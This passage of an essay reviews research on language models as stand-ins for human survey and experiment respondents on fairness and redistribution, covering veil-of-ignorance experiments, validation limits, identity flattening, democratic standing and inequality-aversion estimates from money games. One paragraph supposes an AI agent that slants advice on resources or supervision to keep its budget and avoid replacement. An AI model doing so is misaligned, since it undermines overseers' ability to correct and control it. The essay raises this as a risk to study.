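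Solving for y_e gives exactly the formula for Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent. Behind the veil, the Atkinson parameter is simply the chooser's risk aversion.

| ε | Certain income as good as the unequal society | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $55,000 | unequal |
| 0.5 | about $43,300 | unequal |
| 1 | about $31,600 | equal |
| 2 | about $18,200 | equal |
| without limit | $10,000 | equal |

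She switches at an ε of about 0.64, which falls between the two groups of published income estimates that Layard and Oparina describe. Human data would therefore support either choice, depending on which type of study the developer trusted.

Harsanyi's chooser, unlike Rawls's, also needs to know how many people are rich. If only a fifth of the unequal society earned $100,000, its average would be $28,000 and even she would prefer the equal one. So a researcher who puts a model behind a veil should state the probabilities, and Neuman proposes varying them between test conditions.

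### What students chose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that philosophers had made no progress by arguing about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and that someone should test this experimentally. They recruited groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic version of the experiment, 34 groups considered four principles for choosing among income distributions. A practice problem shows how the principles differ.

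| Distribution | Average income | Lowest income | Gap between highest and lowest | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,750 | $12,000 | $20,000 | highest average |
| 2 | $19,150 | $13,000 | $15,000 | highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $19,850 | $14,000 | $17,000 | highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $18,050 | $15,000 | $6,000 | highest floor |

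The distribution with the highest average income represents Harsanyi's view, and the one with the highest minimum income represents Rawls's. Each distribution has five income classes. In the practice problem, the students learned that the probabilities of landing in each class, from top to bottom, were 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 percent. In the paid rounds, they saw each distribution's average but not the probabilities.

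Each student first passed a comprehension test. In each of four rounds, the student then chose a principle, drew a slip from a bag that assigned an income class, and received a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what the other principles would have paid. The five students then discussed which principle to adopt as a group, for higher stakes. They adopted one only if everyone agreed in a secret ballot. If they couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

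Of the 34 groups, 23 chose the highest average with a floor. One chose the highest floor, which is Rawls's principle, and one chose the highest average, which is Harsanyi's. Among all 81 groups that chose a principle in any version of the experiment, 63 chose the highest average with a floor and only one chose Rawls's principle. In their discussions, students worried about people going hungry but also wanted to keep the incentive to work and the chance of a large income. One student wanted to be rich, but not with "the feeling that there are people hungry".

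Frohlich and Oppenheimer also checked whether the students were just reacting to talk of justice. For six groups, they removed every reference to it and presented the principles as rules for committees. Four of the six still chose a floor, and the other two chose the highest average. Six groups are weak evidence, but Neuman wants this kind of control for models.

The students' agreement is less useful to a developer than it looks, because the principle they agreed on doesn't specify the size of the floor, which is the distributive parameter. In the practice problem, a floor of $12,000 selects distribution 1, as Harsanyi's rule does, and a floor of $15,000 selects distribution 4, as Rawls's does. Groups that chose a floor set it at an average of $10,269 in Manitoba, $10,983 in Maryland and $11,272 in Florida, but $19,733 in Poland.

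### The same experiment with model agents

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with groups of language-model agents. Each agent's prompt gave it a name, a bank balance, notes from earlier rounds and an instruction to behave like a college student. The agents ranked the principles, chose among them in practice rounds, discussed them in turn for up to ten rounds and voted by secret ballot. The researchers dropped the comprehension test, didn't let agents propose principles of their own and represented earnings only as numbers in a prompt.

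The main comparison used 33 groups running on three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5: Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. Deck and colleagues then tried a Chinese set of models (DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni 30B) and an American set (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast). All nine models date from 2025. Finally, they returned to the Gemini models and varied the language of the prompts. The figures in the table are numbers of groups.

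| Who decided | Highest average with a floor | Highest floor | Highest average | Highest average with a limited gap | No agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5, main comparison | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Chinese set | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| American set | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 in English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
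| Gemini 2.5 in Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 in Spanish | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

Most groups of both kinds chose the floor constraint, 88 percent of the Gemini groups and 68 percent of the student groups. Deck and colleagues conclude that model groups are more uniform and disagree less. However, the human disagreement comes from an accident in the original study. According to Frohlich and Oppenheimer, all seven groups that failed to agree were in Poland, where the experimenters inadvertently asked students to vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse. Elsewhere, groups could go back to talking, and every group that needed a unanimous decision reached one. Among groups that agreed, 23 of 27 student groups and 29 of 30 Gemini groups chose the floor constraint, a difference that could easily be chance with so few groups.

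The individual rankings are better evidence of uniformity. Deck and colleagues found that agents' own final rankings moved much closer to the group's decision than students' did. A developer who polled the agents one by one after the discussion would therefore see less disagreement among them than among students.

The match on the most popular principle is also weaker support for the view from everywhere than it appears. The agents had instructions to act like college students, so the experiment tested simulated respondents rather than models answering without an assigned persona. The original study is well known, and its main finding may well have been in the training data. Deck and colleagues also report which principle each group chose but not how high a floor it set, so the results can't show whether the models would have recovered that number.

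The other models' results make it hard to say what "the model's view" would be. Fourteen of the 33 groups in the Chinese set chose the highest floor (maximin), which only one of the 81 human groups adopted. The country labels may mislead, since each set contains just three models of different sizes, and Gemini is also American. But a developer would have found strong support for maximin among agents from the Chinese set and almost none among Gemini agents.

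When the same Gemini models worked in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with four in English. Spanish-speaking agents started with more varied rankings and kept more of that variety through the discussion. Deck and colleagues say they can't explain the mechanism.

### Choosing a society to live in

In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a poster at a 2025 workshop of the EC conference on economics and computation, Dong, Ma and colleagues came closer to asking models for their own preferences. They asked four open models (deepseek-r1, gemma3, phi4 and qwen3) to choose among four societies, each with a high and a low income. They told each model that it would be randomly assigned to one of the two positions.

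| Society | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 |

All four models avoided A, the most unequal society. Gemma3 and qwen3 favoured B or C, while phi4 consistently chose D. If the two positions are equally likely, the Atkinson formula can convert these choices into ranges of ε, its measure of inequality aversion. A is best when ε is below about 0.5, B or C when it is between about 0.5 and 3.9, and D when it is higher. Phi4's answers therefore imply an extreme aversion to inequality, near or beyond the top of the published estimates for people, while gemma3's and qwen3's are consistent with almost any ε in the range for B or C.

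Dong and colleagues then gave each society a low, moderate or high level of social mobility, meaning the chance of moving from the low income to the high one. This made twelve options, and each model answered 100 times. Deepseek-r1, which had avoided society A before, now chose it 33 times, always with moderate or high mobility. This is sensible, because people who start on the low income are less likely to stay there when mobility is higher.

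The answers for society D make less sense. Everyone there earns $40,000 whichever group they are in, so the three mobility versions are identical in income. Yet of the 190 answers that picked D, 145 chose the version labelled high mobility, 45 the moderate one and none the low one. Phi4 chose D with high mobility all 100 times. Using the label to break a tie is harmless, but it suggests that wording alone can steer a model's choice. Neuman proposes his tests to detect this kind of response.

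In the last part, the models started from a known position and decided whether to stay or migrate. Society A now had low mobility, B moderate and C high. Starting on $100,000 in A, the models chose to move to C in 61 of 100 answers and to stay in 8. Starting on $10,000 in A, they chose C 78 times. C was the most common choice from every starting point outside C. Starting on the high income in C, the models chose to move to B in 53 of 90 valid answers, and starting on the low income, they did so in 48 of 100.

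Dong and colleagues call the preference for B among those starting in C a status quo effect, though status quo bias normally keeps people where they are. Perhaps the models interpreted the offer to migrate as a suggestion to do so. Either way, the starting position changed the answers, though it should be irrelevant to a judge with no social position who is asked which society is fairest. The survey question was where the respondent would go rather than which society is fairest, so a changed answer doesn't prove that a model is partial. The study also had no human sample, but Dong and colleagues plan to add one.

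### Having no stake is only half of impartiality

A judge can favour one side because she gains from the verdict, or because of views she picked up long before the case. A football referee with no money on the match, for example, may still have grown up supporting one of the teams. Today's chatbots don't gain when taxes fall, so they lack the first kind of partiality, but they could still have the second.

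The veil of ignorance doesn't help with the second kind either. It works on people because they care what happens to them. A student who might draw the lowest income has a reason to think about the poor, and her fear of a bad draw determines how much weight she gives them. Nothing bad happens to a model that draws the $10,000 income. Its choice still depends on some attitude to risk, but that attitude can only come from its training and the prompt.

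The experiments fit this explanation. Gemini, DeepSeek and phi4 all lack a social class. If that were enough to determine a fair distribution, they should have given similar answers. Their disagreement must come from some other difference between them, such as their training text, later training or size.

A defender of the view from everywhere could reply that impartial judges may disagree, as Rawls and Harsanyi did, so the models' disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is biased. This is right, but if several distributive parameters are compatible with impartiality, a developer who picks a model is also picking the parameter, and she can hardly claim, as she would want to, that an impartial judge picked it for her. The reply also does little to explain the Spanish results, since translating a question changes nobody's income and so shouldn't change an impartial judge's answer.

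Neuman concedes much of this. He points out that the training text isn't a democratic sample of humanity. Wealthier and better-connected people produce more of it, outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups, and developers' filtering distorts the proportions further. Developers could add missing voices, but they would have to decide how much each one should count. They could weight them by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and Neuman says there is no neutral choice. A view from everywhere therefore can't yield a judgment until someone chooses the weights. A school district that wanted to ask a model how much the worse-off should count would first have to make a very similar decision.

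He also thinks models may come to have a stake in the outcome. A chatbot that answers one question loses nothing whichever pupil gets the tutoring. An agent with a lasting memory, a role in an organisation and a target to meet may do better at its task if it keeps its budget and avoids replacement. Its advice about who should get resources, or how closely people should supervise it, could then favour its own role even if it has no feelings.

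Neuman therefore limits models to an advisory and experimental role. A model can identify which principle a policy relies on, compare judgments across different wordings, and suggest whose objections a committee has overlooked. These uses don't require the model to be impartial, because people can check its suggestions and ignore the bad ones. But he writes that models "cannot legitimate a distribution simply by recommending it". For legitimacy, he looks instead to public reasoning, accountable institutions and the participation of the people affected, who have political standing as well as opinions.

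## The case for keeping human respondents

Neuman's point about political standing would hold even if language models predicted people's answers perfectly. Other arguments for keeping human respondents are based on doubts about the predictions, the most basic being whether anyone can tell how accurate they are.

### Accuracy with nothing to check it against

Simulation saves researchers the most effort where human answers are hardest to get. Its advocates give the examples of people in the past, elites, small minorities, and questionnaires too long for anyone to finish. But researchers measure a simulation's accuracy by comparing it with human answers, which they don't have in these cases. They have little need for a simulation when they already have plenty of human answers to check it against.

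Researchers usually address this by showing that a model matches people in one setting and then using it in a related one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss many examples, including a team that reproduced human patterns in trust games and concluded that models could be used to study human trust more broadly. They also cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, of which only the GPT-4 study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested a model on new scenarios. In the other 52, the experiment may have been in the model's training data.

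Reproducing known effects isn't enough either. When Cui and colleagues repeated 156 published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, the models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. A model with both rates would report an effect about equally often whether or not people show one, so the report by itself would be worthless. (The predicted sizes can still be informative, as GPT-4's correlation with measured effects suggests.)

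The best reply is to test the model on held-out questions, which people answer but which the researcher doesn't use to choose the prompt. Hullman and colleagues describe a version by Manning and Horton that gives a statistical guarantee. The researcher lists every question she cares about. For the spectator experiment, five prize sizes, four levels of waste and two rules for picking the winner would make 40 questions. She draws some at random and puts them to people. She then uses part of the answers to choose the best prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. Because she drew the questions at random, the measured accuracy is a fair estimate for the whole list, even if the model has memorized some of the questions.

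The strength of the guarantee depends on how many questions the researcher tests. Suppose the model passes on all 20 questions drawn at random from a very long list. A model that failed on 14 percent of the list would pass 20 in a row about 5 percent of the time, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. So the researcher can't rule out a failure rate of one question in eight.

The guarantee is also limited to what is on the list. A model that scores perfectly on cash prizes may still be wrong about tutoring hours or lost wages. There is good reason to expect such errors, since people in dictator games share losses differently from gains, and estimates of the Atkinson parameter depend on the kind of question. A model validated on one kind of question would have to predict how much people's answers change on another. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*,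 argues that models succeed by interpolating between patterns in their training data, and that a model fine-tuned on economic games might fail badly in an unfamiliar scenario.

Even on the listed questions, small errors can ruin an estimate if they differ between groups. Let Z be 1 for a rich respondent and 0 for a poor one, let D be the true gap between the two groups' average transfers, and let e be the model's error. A researcher who uses the model's answers will estimate

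$$\hat D = D + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, e)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

The last term is the average error for the rich minus the average error for the poor. Suppose rich spectators transfer $2 and poor ones $3, and the model predicts $2.50 for both. With equal numbers in each group, the model's errors average zero and its overall average is correct, but its predictions show no gap between the groups when the true gap is $1. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90 percent accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

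To rule this out, the researcher would need to know how the model's errors vary with everything in her analysis, and Hullman and colleagues point out that if she knew that, she would no longer need the simulation.

The problem is less severe for a school district, which could survey some of the parents and test the model against their answers. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) treats human respondents as still necessary and proposes a rule of this sort, under which researchers use a model's estimates only after calibrating them on human data and showing that they fall within a margin set in advance.

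The validation argument would be much weaker if researchers registered simulated answers to new distributive questions before surveying people, and found that errors stayed small even as the questions became less like those already tested. GPT-4's success in predicting the results of unpublished experiments is a start, but those results were differences between conditions in American samples. Researchers also cannot use this kind of test to check simulations of people who have died.

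### Answering as a group, or as outsiders imagine it

Online text rarely states who wrote it, and when it mentions a blind person, the writer is often sighted. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that a model told to answer as a blind person will therefore tend to sound like a sighted person imagining one. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

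The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then prompted four models from 2023 (Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4) to speak from each identity's perspective. They collected 100 free-text answers per question from each model and each human group.

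Each model's answers were compared with those of insiders and outsiders on six measures of wording, meaning and ratings. With four models, there were 24 comparisons for the question of what it is like to have a given identity in America, and 48 for a pair of political questions. The table shows in how many of these comparisons the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers.

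| Persona | Life in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

The counts on the political questions were also above half for Generation Z (27) and women (26). When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that the white persona does badly for a different reason, which is that white Americans seldom remark on being white, so much of the text that mentions it comes from other people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, because the identities barely changed anyone's answers.

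All four models also gave less varied answers than people with the same identity on nearly every measure. A set of 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five possible ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text. Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't fix the problem. At 1.4 it was producing gibberish, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures. Replacing a label like "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved answers closer to those of group members, but not all the way, and it helped less for white men and women.

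The study has weaknesses. The six measures overlap, so 32 out of 48 is weaker evidence than 32 independent experiments would be. Participants rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, which could account for some of the difference in ratings, though not in wording or meaning. The researchers deliberately chose the political topics on which groups differ most. No question asked anyone to divide money, and the models are several generations old. Wang and colleagues predict that the problems will last as long as companies train models to predict online text.

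If they are right, a simulated poor respondent may give the answer that better-off writers expect from the poor, and 1,000 of them may give it almost unanimously. Those answers would be a bad guide to people's views on redistribution, since Harrs and Sterba found that people's fairness principles divide them more than their incomes do. Hullman and colleagues also cite evidence that models are less consistent when a persona's view conflicts with its profile, as with a conservative who welcomes immigration. Rich people who want higher taxes and poor people who oppose them are such cases, and economists need their answers to distinguish principle from self-interest.

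Defenders of simulation can reply that labels such as "Black woman" or "age 52, low income" give a model far too little information. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of in-depth interviews with about 1,000 people. It then reproduced their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Madden reports that accuracy also differed less between political, racial and gender groups with these interviews than with demographic prompts. This answers the charge of caricature well, but it hardly helps anyone hoping to do without respondents, since each persona requires an interview with a real person.

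Repeating the insider-outsider comparison with current models, rich and poor participants, and questions about redistribution could settle much of this. The objection would mostly no longer apply if the models' simulated answers for poor people were at least as close to poor people's own answers as to rich people's guesses, and varied as much as poor people's own answers do.

### Choices that cost the chooser something

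Economists pay participants in dictator games because they doubt that people are as generous with money as they say they are. A participant who gives away 3 dollars goes home with 3 dollars less, but a language model loses nothing by writing "I give 3 dollars". Because the model has learned mostly from text, its answer may reflect what people say they would give rather than what they actually give.

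The objection is most serious for the envy and guilt parameters, because both concern the player's own money. Even small exaggerations can matter, since a Fehr-Schmidt dictator switches from keeping everything to splitting equally at a guilt parameter of 0.5. If people write as though theirs were 0.55 but act as though it were 0.45, a model that learned from their writing would predict an equal split when they actually keep everything.

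People's responses can help predict their choices even when the responses have no consequences for them. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014) recorded people's brain activity while they considered items without having to choose. Using statistical models that linked this activity to actual choices, they predicted choices among new items and by new groups of people. The method still needed real choices to establish the link, and the study didn't involve redistribution or language models.

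A second reply is that much of the human evidence on fairness also comes from people with no personal stake, including spectators and Layard and Oparina's respondents. Anyone who rejects simulated answers for lack of a stake would have to reject this evidence too, along with the idea that having no stake makes a judge more trustworthy.

Human spectators differ from models in that their decisions can change a real worker's pay, but experimenters could remove this difference by paying workers according to a model's decisions. They can't give a model a human spectator's experience of needing money, and whether that experience matters for prediction is an open question. The argument from stakes is therefore much stronger against using models to estimate envy and guilt than against using them to predict spectators' decisions.

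A respondent's answer to a redistribution survey won't change her taxes, but she knows whether she would gain or lose from the policy. Harrs and Sterba's respondents were divided less by income than by fairness principles, but income might have mattered more if each answer had set the respondent's tax bill.

A direct test would give the same choices to people playing for real money, people imagining the money, and a model. If the model predicted the paid choices at least as well as the imagined choices did, even as the sums grew, its lack of a stake would not matter for prediction. If it matched only the people imagining the money, the critics would be right that the lack of a stake matters.

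### A claim to be asked

Some critics would object to a school district that used a model instead of contacting parents, even if the model predicted every parent's answer correctly. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?*, argue that parts of the democratic process have value beyond the decisions they produce, and that language models shouldn't take these parts over. When a district only predicts parents' answers, the parents supply information, perhaps without knowing it, but they don't help govern the schools as they would if they took part in setting the rule.

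Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, make a related case against "Democratic AI", a project in which Koster and colleagues used machine learning to design an economic mechanism that a majority of people would prefer. They argue that democracy involves not only finding the most popular policy but also leadership, competing organisations and deliberation, in which people may change their minds. A model could therefore correctly predict what parents think before a public meeting but not what they would think afterwards. Revel and Pénigaud, in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, similarly stress that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, so there may be no fixed answer for a model to predict.

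According to *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024), simulated participants represent people only in the very weak sense that the model once processed text people wrote and a development team now uses it to stand in for them. Wang and colleagues add a historical reason for caution: researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of working with blind people, and the medical treatments carers wanted for autistic people have often taken precedence over the accommodations autistic people preferred.

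The opposing view is that asking people is just a way to find out what they want, so a better way should replace it. IE University describes proposals to rely less on votes and more on data from people's apps and payments, which proponents say reveal preferences more accurately. Few defenders of AI prediction go that far. Cerina and Rouméas argue only that more accurate election polls could be good for democracy (*The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling*, 2025). Lim and Savulescu would let policymakers use predicted preferences to screen policies for likely objections and to check their own beliefs about what the public will accept (*AI preference prediction and policy making*, 2026).

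The accuracy view is more persuasive about surveys than about votes. Layard and Oparina questioned 2,068 people in a country of nearly 70 million, and nobody thinks they wronged everyone else. A survey that leaves out more than 99.9 percent of the public can't be meant to give each person a say, so it seems odd to object when researchers use a model and leave out the rest.

One reason to keep human respondents is that a random sample gives everyone a chance to be asked, and people can say things the researcher didn't expect. A fifth of Layard and Oparina's respondents said the questions made no sense, which is useful to know before basing a policy on the answers. Another reason is that a survey used to set a rule partly serves as a vote. Simulating parents for a journal article decides nothing for them, but a district that uses the result as its distributive parameter decides who gets tutored.

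Medicine has a similar dispute about patients who can't speak for themselves. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, discuss software that infers which treatment an unconscious patient would have wanted. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, deny that a digital twin respects the patient's autonomy. Even if Earp and colleagues are right, the patient's case gives little support to the school district, because the parents can answer for themselves.

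A middle position is to let models extrapolate from what people have said themselves. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* proposes giving each voter a digital twin as an assistant, because citizens can't take part in every decision. The researchers trained models including Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on choices that Brazilian volunteers had already made between policy proposals in 2022.

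The argument from standing already grants that models are accurate, so measuring their accuracy cannot weaken it, but evidence about what people want could. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75 percent of Chinese respondents, 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons. But *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* found that people want a human to make the final decision when AI supports important decisions about them. Neither survey asked whether people would let a model answer for them on how to share money. Much of the objection would disappear if a community knowingly agreed to that and could withdraw its agreement, but getting that agreement would require asking the community first.

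## Do models show human inequality aversion in money games?

Dictator and ultimatum games make it easy to check the accuracy that the argument from standing assumes. Economists have published hundreds of estimates of people's envy and guilt parameters, and a researcher can run the same games with a model in an afternoon. Several teams have done so, and their results conflict, partly because the models differ and partly because of how the teams calculated the parameters.

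### Envy and guilt in six early models

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked nine language models to play both roles in the ultimatum game. They told the proposer how much money it had, between 2 and 10 dollars, and asked for an offer in whole dollars. They told the responder how much the proposer had and what the offer was, and asked it to accept or reject. They gave each model each prompt 100 times.

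The models also had to work out what each player would receive. Six did so correctly often enough for the researchers to analyse their choices: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B, all from 2023 or January 2024. Two other versions of Llama 2 and a small Mistral model failed. The caption to the fitted parameters gives 56 game settings, the same number as for the paper's gambling games, but the appendix describes only ten settings for each role in the ultimatum game.

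To get the envy parameter (α), Ross and colleagues found the smallest offer that a model accepted more than half the time. Call it s, and call the pool of money P. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{s}{P - 2s}$$

This is the acceptance condition from the Fehr-Schmidt model, solved for α. For the guilt parameter (β), they used the model's average offer as a proposer, which we can call o:

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{o}{P}$$

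The study compared its results with the human values in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper and concluded that the models scored higher on guilt and lower on envy than people. The exception on envy was Llama 2 13B, which rejected every offer and so had an enormous envy parameter (α).

Most of the models accepted offers that people tend to refuse, which supports the finding on envy fairly well. The finding on guilt lacks a solid basis because the formula for β is reversed. It assigns the maximum guilt, a β of 1, to a proposer who offers nothing, and 0 to one who gives everything away.

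The formula would be right for a dictator who can either keep the whole pool of P dollars or switch to an equal split that gives each player o dollars. Keeping everything is worth P − βP to her and the equal split is worth o, so she is indifferent when β = 1 − o/P. Here a low o means a lot of guilt, because she would give up the whole pool for a small equal payment. But an ultimatum offer doesn't mark the point where the proposer is indifferent between these two options.

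The table applies the printed formula to the average offers that Ross and colleagues report.

| Model | Average offer (% of pool) | β from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51 | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46 | 0.54 |

The formula assigns the least guilt to the most generous model. It would turn typical human offers of 40 to 50 percent into a β between 0.50 and 0.60, at least as high as the β of most of these models. The models' guilt scores exceed the human ones only because the human figures were calculated differently.

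Even a corrected formula couldn't estimate guilt from ultimatum offers alone, because a completely selfish proposer will offer 45 percent if she expects the other player to refuse anything lower. An average offer of 62 percent can't come from guilt, because a proposer who gives away more than half ends up with less than the other player.

### Gemma and the missing 24 percent

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on Gemma-7B, a small open model that Google released in 2024. They estimated α (envy) at about 0.454 and β (guilt) at about 0.542. They describe this as a reversal of the human pattern, in which α is usually larger. The typical human values they cite are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

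Under the acceptance formula, a responder with an α of 0.454 refuses any offer below 0.454 / 1.908 of the pool, or about 24 percent. Yet Corazzini and colleagues also report that Gemma accepts any positive offer.

The explanation is that the threshold is defined as the lowest whole-number offer that Gemma accepts more than half the time, in pools of 2 to 10 units. It is reported as "close to 1", but 1 unit is half of a pool of 2 and only a tenth of a pool of 10. A responder with an α of 0.454 would accept 1 unit in pools of 2, 3 and 4, where it is at least 25 percent of the total, but would refuse it in larger pools. In a pool of 10, the same responder would also refuse 2 units. The estimated α therefore contradicts the reported behaviour in six of the nine pools.

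Whole-number offers also make the calculated α depend on the size of the pool. If a responder accepts 1 unit and refuses 0, the formula gives an α of 0.125 in a pool of 10, 0.5 in a pool of 4 and 1 in a pool of 3. In a pool of 2, it divides by zero. The responder's behaviour is the same in every case, and since nobody offered half a unit, the true α could be anywhere between zero and the calculated value.

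Corazzini and colleagues don't say how they combined the pools. They may have used an average threshold and an average pool. With a pool of 6, the middle of the range, a threshold of 1.43 gives an α of almost exactly 0.454. When they had Gemma play as Joseph or Kelly to test for gender differences, they found thresholds of 1.46 and 1.52, so 1.43 is at least plausible. An average threshold of 1.43 would also mean that Gemma refused an offer of 1 in some pools.

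The backwards formula gives a β of 0.542 for an average offer of 45.8 percent. Gemma offered 46 to 48 percent in the runs with Joseph and Kelly, so its guilt parameter, β, probably has the same fault, although Corazzini and colleagues describe a larger β as a sign of larger offers.

The contrast with people is also less certain than it looks. Gemma's envy is almost exactly the human average in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. Most of the people in *Inferring Hidden Motives* also had more guilt than envy, so this supposedly inhuman pattern may be quite common.

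### Four models and a hundred dollars

Larger pools avoid the rounding problem. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had four models divide 100 dollars and compared their choices with human data from Mei and colleagues (2024). The models were GPT-4o (November 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model played each role 100 times without a persona.

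In the dictator game, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did. GPT-4o gave exactly 50 dollars every time. In the ultimatum game, only Qwen's offers differed significantly from people's, and they were higher. Every model except DeepSeek would accept a lower offer than people would. GPT-4o would accept 1 dollar in all 100 runs.

Wang, Yao and colleagues don't fit Fehr-Schmidt parameters, but GPT-4o's answers are uniform enough to put bounds on them. As a responder, it accepts 1 dollar out of 100, so its α (envy) is at most 1/98, or about 0.01. As a dictator, it splits equally, so its β (guilt) is at least 0.5. If the Fehr-Schmidt model correctly describes its choices, GPT-4o does show more guilt than envy, and this result doesn't depend on the faulty formula.

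The models' choices also varied less than people's. For these three decisions and two from other games, Wang, Yao and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each player's choices as a fraction of the available range, then averaged the results. The average was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama and 0.110 for Qwen. It was lowest for the two larger models, at 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek.

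GPT-4o nevertheless passed a Turing test in every game. The test compares one choice drawn from the model with one drawn from the human data and checks which is more common among people. A model that always gives a popular answer does well, as it would in the life-story experiment.

The choices also depended on details of the prompt. Replacing a free answer with a menu in 5-dollar steps significantly changed the result in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. Personas mattered most for responders, whose answers changed significantly in just over half of the comparisons. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *Benevolent Dictators?* about dictator-game studies, many of which ignore the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the question).

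### Does half mean equal?

The estimate of GPT-4o's guilt parameter assumes that the model gives away 50 dollars because it prefers equality. Brookins and DeBacker (2024) interpret GPT-3.5's behaviour similarly in *Playing games with GPT*. They found that it tended to give away half its money in the dictator game, and concluded that it favoured fairness even more than human participants did. But a model might also give half because English text so often describes two people sharing things equally, without regard to what either player ends up with.

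Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, found a way to separate the two explanations. They repeated the experiment but changed what a donation was worth, so that each dollar the dictator gave up could become more or less than a dollar for the recipient. If the dictator starts with 100 dollars and the recipient gets m dollars for each dollar donated, the donation g that makes the two players equal satisfies

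$$100 - g = m g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g = \frac{100}{1+m}$$

The table works this out for a few illustrative values.

| Value of a donated dollar to the recipient | Donation that equalises payoffs | Donation out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $67 | $50 |
| $1 | $50 | $50 |
| $2 | $33 | $50 |
| $3 | $25 | $50 |

In the ordinary dictator game (second row), the two explanations predict the same donation, so repeating the game could not have distinguished them. An altruist, who wants the other player to have more money regardless of who is ahead, will usually give more as donations become more valuable, whereas someone who wants equality will give less.

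Dodivers and Rafai concluded that ChatGPT-3.5's donations reflected a focal point (an obvious number to settle on) rather than fairness, and that GPT-4o's donations fitted altruism better than inequality aversion. If they are right, neither model's equal split is evidence of the guilt that Fehr and Schmidt had in mind.

Their test doesn't completely rule out altruism. A dictator who maximises ln x + ln y, where x is her own payoff and y the recipient's, cares about the recipient and still gives exactly half at every value of m. That is a rather special kind of altruist, though, and other evidence makes habit more likely for GPT-3.5. Henry (2024), in *Prompting Fairness*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo play 70 rounds as dictator, and it gave exactly 50 dollars in 56 of them. It departed from half only in rounds where Henry gave it a persona. As a rancher, it once gave all its money to a recipient in need,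 and it gave a millionaire as little as 10 dollars.

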